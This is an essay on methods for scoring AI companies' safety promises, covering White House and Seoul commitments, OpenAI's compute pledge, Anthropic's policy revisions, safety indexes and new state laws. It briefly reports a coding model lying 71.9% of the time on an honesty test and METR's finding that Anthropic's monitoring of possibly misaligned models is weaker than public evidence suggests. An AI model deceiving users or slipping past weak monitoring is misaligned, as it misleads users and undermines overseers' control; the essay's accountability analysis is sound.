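GPT-2 has become a common example of a false alarm. People recalled it in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. After Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public, Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, cited GPT-2 as evidence that such warnings are a "routine". The comparison is a fair reminder that companies gain publicity from calling their products dangerous, but Anthropic had more evidence in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019. Its model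 had found software flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

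## Scoring the safety promises of AI companies

A warning about a new technology can take decades to prove right or wrong. A company's safety promise is usually easier to judge, because the company chose the wording and often set a deadline. But the company holds most of the evidence, and it can rewrite the promise before anyone checks.

### From a promise to a score

The sampling frame is every safety promise the company has made, each copied with its date from the original document. Companies make these promises in policies, agreements with governments, blog posts and testimony to legislators. Archived copies are essential because a company's website may show only its current promises. The method then has four more steps.

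1. Split each promise into indicators, which are questions that a grader can answer with yes or no.
2. Decide what evidence would count, and by what date, before looking at what the companies did.
3. Have two people score every indicator separately, and publish how often they disagreed.
4. Give each promise one of the statuses below.

| Status | When to use it |
| --- | --- |
| Kept | Evidence shows that the company did what it promised in time |
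| Broken | Evidence shows that it didn't |
| No evidence | Outsiders can't tell |
| Disputed | The graders still disagree about what the promise required |
| Withdrawn | The company dropped or weakened the promise |
| Not yet due | The deadline hasn't passed, or the promise depends on something that hasn't happened |

A company may guard its models well without saying how, because the details would help a thief, so a lack of public evidence doesn't mean it has broken a promise to secure them. But if a company promised to publish a document and nobody can find it after a proper search, the company has probably broken its promise.

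An early example of such scoring dates from October 2023, when the British government recommended 42 safety practices and six companies published their policies on the same day. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave each company 0, 1 or 2 points per practice, with at least two people checking every score. Anthropic came first with 82% and Meta last with 48%. Because the practices were recommendations, a company could score badly without breaking a promise. The reviewers published their spreadsheet so that readers could change the scores. All six companies met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a sign that it was too vague.

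### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. Each of the 16 companies was scored on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company got one point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required, and zero otherwise.

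The published abstract by Wang and colleagues gives an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The next table shows the results for each commitment.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made content | 4 | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 75% |
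| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 100% |
| Testing by attacking the model (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% | 100% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 100% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% | 67% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them can run a copy. In the abstract, 11 of the 16 companies, including Palantir, score zero on this commitment. The tables give Palantir all three points, which leaves ten companies at zero and raises the average to 23%. Those three points also account for most of the difference between the overall average of 52% and the 53% in the full version.

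The 92% score for watermarks is misleading because it covers only audio and images. Half of the companies made no models that produce either, so each received all four points for having nothing to label. Excluding those 32 points from both the points earned and the points available lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. Every indicator also counts equally, so public reporting has more than three times the weight of rewards for reporting flaws. If the eight commitments counted equally instead, the average would be 49% and OpenAI would score 85%.

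Two graders scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. With only two possible scores and about half of them positive, two people guessing at random would agree about 50% of the time, so the graders' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Most of the disagreement came from the wording. It is hard to say, for example, what a company must do to "advance privacy". All four researchers discussed the 117 disagreements and settled on a final score for each. They refined their criteria as they went, which is less strict than fixing them beforehand, but they published a justification for every score.

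### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found too little public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so a zero doesn't show that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so the 17% score for model weight security reflects how much companies disclosed about their security more than how secure they were. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that companies could disclose more without helping thieves, since at least one company had satisfied each of the three security indicators.

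A point can also be too generous. The graders gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something else that worked against those steps. Meta got a point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but they would presumably have advertised that without any promise to the White House.

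The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The members may have kept their promises better, or they may just have published more. Some commitments were also barely relevant to several of the other companies. For example, some had promised to protect model weights but mostly don't develop their own models.

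The original wording also limited which models the promises covered. The first seven companies made them only for models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant better than GPT-4 and its rivals. The companies that signed in September 2023 made them for models better than their own best one. Wang and colleagues instead scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. This is simpler, but a company in the first group could argue that a weaker flagship was exempt.

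### Sending in a test report

Outsiders can check some promises without relying on what companies publish. In February 2024 a reviewer assessed how well companies were keeping their promises to the American and British governments about reports of security flaws. The reviewer read about each company's procedure and then submitted test reports to see whether it worked. The next table compares some of these scores with those Wang and colleagues gave for the commitment to reward people who report flaws.

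| | Test reports, February 2024 | Public documents, end of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 20 of 20 | 50% |
| Nvidia | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18 of 20 | 100% |
| Anthropic | 13 of 20 | 100% |
| OpenAI | 12 of 20 | 100% |
| Stability AI | 1 of 20 | 0% |

Nvidia got full marks in one exercise and none in the other. Both results can be right, because the reviewer asked whether people could easily report a flaw and get a reply, while Wang and colleagues looked for prizes and bounties. Procedures may also have changed in the ten months between the two. But someone who saw only one column would be misled about how Nvidia or OpenAI treats people who find flaws.

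The test was easy. A company could earn 17 points by listing an email address and answering messages sent to it, which would have put it in the top five. The reviewer found every company's press contact within minutes, so the companies evidently knew how to make themselves reachable. This kind of test is better evidence than a policy document because it can reveal that nobody answers a listed address. It doesn't work for every promise, because a researcher can't try to steal a company's model weights to see how well it protects them.

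The score still depends on how strictly the grader reads the promise. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from July 2024, reported that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded flaws in its models, although the commitment covered them, and that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks from theirs. But the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the commitment's language was so vague that even a programme with many exclusions "arguably complies". A record should therefore include a score for literal compliance and a note on whether the action served the promise's purpose.

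### Promises that disappear

When a company rewrites its safety policy, a promise it was about to break can disappear from the list that scorers check. Medical researchers usually avoid a similar bias by counting patients who drop out of a trial as part of their originally assigned group. Scorers can likewise judge each promise as the company first made it.

Suppose a company makes ten promises. It keeps five, breaks one and withdraws four. It later adds four easy promises and keeps all of them.

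| What the scorer counts | Kept | Total | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original promises still in force | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| All the original promises | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| The promises in the current policy | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The company looks best to someone who reads only its current policy. The fairest single figure for the original promises is the 50% it kept, but the scorer should also report that it broke 10% and withdrew 40%. Withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it secretly, and sometimes the company replaces the promise with a better one. The scorer should therefore record what replaced each promise and whether the company changed it long before it mattered, shortly before, or after failing to keep it.

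A small real example comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling models that could cause a catastrophe. The policy required tests at least every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and extended the interval to six months. It said the delay had improved the tests and a longer interval would prevent rushed ones. The explanation is reasonable, and a three-day delay hardly matters. But Anthropic did miss its original deadline, and anyone who scored the same tests against the new wording would count them as early. Outsiders know about the delay only because Anthropic reviewed its own record and published what it found.

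### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. In the extreme case, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The promise to publish is easy to score. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute produces twice a year, covers seven of the companies that signed. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed under its old name, Zhipu) had not, so they broke the promise. xAI kept it late. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's first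 draft consisted largely of placeholders and that a more complete version came six months late.

The promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous is much harder to score, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The Seoul text also allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. Still, a company that rewrites its framework hasn't withdrawn what it told governments in Seoul. The 2024 wording should stay on the list, marked "not yet due" until a model crosses a threshold and the company can't make it safe.

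### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams.

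OpenAI promised alignment work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a much weaker promise than the 20% of all its computing power that many people remember. If a company makes such a promise when it has 100 units of computing power and has 1,000 units three years later, it has to give alignment work only 20 units, or 2% of the later total.

The four years end in July 2027, so a strict grader would mark the promise "not yet due" and add that the company seems to have fallen badly behind. A grader who thinks OpenAI dropped the promise along with the team would mark it "withdrawn". Both labels are more accurate than "broken", although the reports make it very unlikely that OpenAI delivered what the team expected. Only OpenAI's own figures would show how much computing power has gone to alignment research elsewhere in the company.

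### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy is the best test of how to score rewritten promises, because the company keeps dated copies of the old versions online. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. After several revisions, the promise was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable.

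| Version | Date | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps that promise, but doubles the time allowed between tests |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Keeps it, but no longer requires protection against some insiders who might steal a model |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do |
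| 3.1 | April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic remains free to pause |

Anthropic made the change in version 2.2 in a footnote, where it would be easy to miss. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. It now also excluded other sophisticated insiders and anyone else whom a state had compromised. The weaker wording was in place when Anthropic first activated the standard for its models that same month.

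Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether either condition is met. It may therefore never have to act on these promises, and a scorer shouldn't count them as kept just because Anthropic hasn't broken them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix for commitments that depend on competitors.

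### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite: it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had become less interested in regulation, and a single company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, a RAND report had found that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable states. Anthropic also argued that if a careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace. It could have technically kept the promise by defining the future safeguards loosely, but thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

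Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, as saying that the promise had created "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to conclude that its models weren't dangerous. Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgments. But if he is right that it existed, strict promises can make a company's risk assessments less honest, which is a serious argument for a weaker promise.

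Not all critics accepted this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Defenders answered that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had never described the promise as depending on competitors, and that if it did, the company could have written that in the policy from the start.

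Anthropic's pause promise is better described as withdrawn than broken. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, so by its own account it never reached the point where the promise required a pause. The promise still doesn't count as kept, since people may have joined, praised or trusted the company partly because of it, and it no longer protects them in the situation for which Anthropic wrote it. Gallagher points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Their forecast deserves credit because they published it more than a year and a half before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

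Anthropic replaced part of the old policy with a public roadmap of non-binding goals, and it promises to grade itself on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves former goals in their original wording. One was to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bounty programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic marked the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Other companies would do well to keep a similar archive, though Anthropic itself decides whether it has met its goals.

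*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic had stopped promising to do something similar, so the pause is evidence that a company may restrain itself without a binding promise. But pausing general release is different from pausing training, and it doesn't count as keeping the promise Anthropic had withdrawn.

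In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announces further steps, Amodei (2026) acknowledges many mistakes but writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy". He mentions times when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Those are real sacrifices if they happened as he describes, but a track record must also include the promises that Anthropic withdrew.

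### Three disputed releases

Gallagher describes three cases in which other companies kept a promise in force but arguably didn't follow it.

| Company | Promise | What happened | The company's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on an honesty test | A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time | The limit didn't apply to a coding model |
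| OpenAI | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour once a model is rated "High" for cybersecurity | It released GPT-5.3-Codex with measures that it admitted might not seem to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards were only for models that can also work alone for long periods |
| Google | New safety tests after a material improvement in performance | It released a version of Gemini that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% | The older tests still applied, and it had also done additional ones |

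By this account, xAI's promise is "broken" unless its original text exempted coding models. Gallagher argues that dishonesty is more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models do. OpenAI's promise is "disputed". Two outside commentators, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear, but no independent body exists to decide. Google's promise is best scored as "no evidence", because outsiders had only a spokesperson's claim about the additional tests.

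Graders could treat such cases more fairly by first scoring the original wording without seeing the company's explanation, then saying whether the explanation changed their minds. An explanation that appears only after the release should carry less weight than an exemption the company wrote down beforehand. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases don't show how often companies follow their frameworks.

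### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For its July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
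| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The scores follow the American system, in which an A is worth 4.0. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier promises to pause. They said OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its requirements depending on what competitors do, and one accused Anthropic of having "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Someone who scored the industry only on current policies would find four companies with fairly detailed frameworks and no sign that they used to promise more.

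The grades don't measure whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic still came first, with the same overall grade as in the previous edition, because the index mostly scores current practice. A company that made many promises and withdrew some can easily outscore one that made none. That is fair for judging which company is safer today, but judging how much to rely on a new promise requires a separate record of whether the company kept its earlier ones.

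The index also relies on public evidence, and the Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are true. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often the reviewers disagreed. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which five of the nine companies did.

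Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safeguards. These are good reasons to be cautious about the exact grades, but they affect the finding that companies withdrew promises much less, since anyone can compare the old and new policies.

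### Evidence that outsiders don't see

Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. In February 2026 it said that its models didn't yet require outside reviews of these reports, but that it was already trying them out. For its review of a report on sabotage by AI, METR (2026), the organisation that measures AI time horizons, received non-public evidence as well as the published material. For a report on the risks of automating AI research, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see how the reviewer's opinion changed, which is seldom possible with a company's own claims.

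The most informative review is of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

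METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Hidden evidence can therefore bias a score in either direction. Wang and colleagues probably underrated companies that protected their models well without disclosing it, whereas a scorer who relied on the public report would have overrated Anthropic's monitoring.

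This is one case, and outsiders can't examine the withheld examples, so they have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. That is still an improvement, because METR has less reason to flatter Anthropic. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. According to *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. With this kind of access, someone could score promises now marked "no evidence", such as those about model weights.

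### What the new laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027. Every large developer must therefore have a dated text that outsiders can score. Companies can be fined for breaking their frameworks, so they have a reason to word their promises carefully and keep them. California also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, which makes it harder to drop a promise unnoticed.

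The laws also provide evidence about outcomes. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A scorer could compare these reports with what the company had promised to prevent. More reports don't necessarily mean worse safety, because a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them.

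Gallagher thinks the laws have three large gaps: they set few minimum standards for what a framework must contain, provide no independent check that the company followed it, and allow the company to weaken it. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy analyst Dean Ball sees the lack of detailed rules as a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know which standards are best. He may be right about that, but legislators could still require checks on whether companies follow the standards they chose.

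A legal duty can also lead a company to separate the promises it makes to comply with the law from its voluntary ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months later. A company could therefore comply fully with the law while withdrawing its most important voluntary promises.

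Illinois will go further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If auditors check only the legal document, they will probably find that the company followed it, because the company wrote it to be easy to follow. They would learn more by also checking the voluntary policies, and by judging the company against the wording in force at the start of the year.
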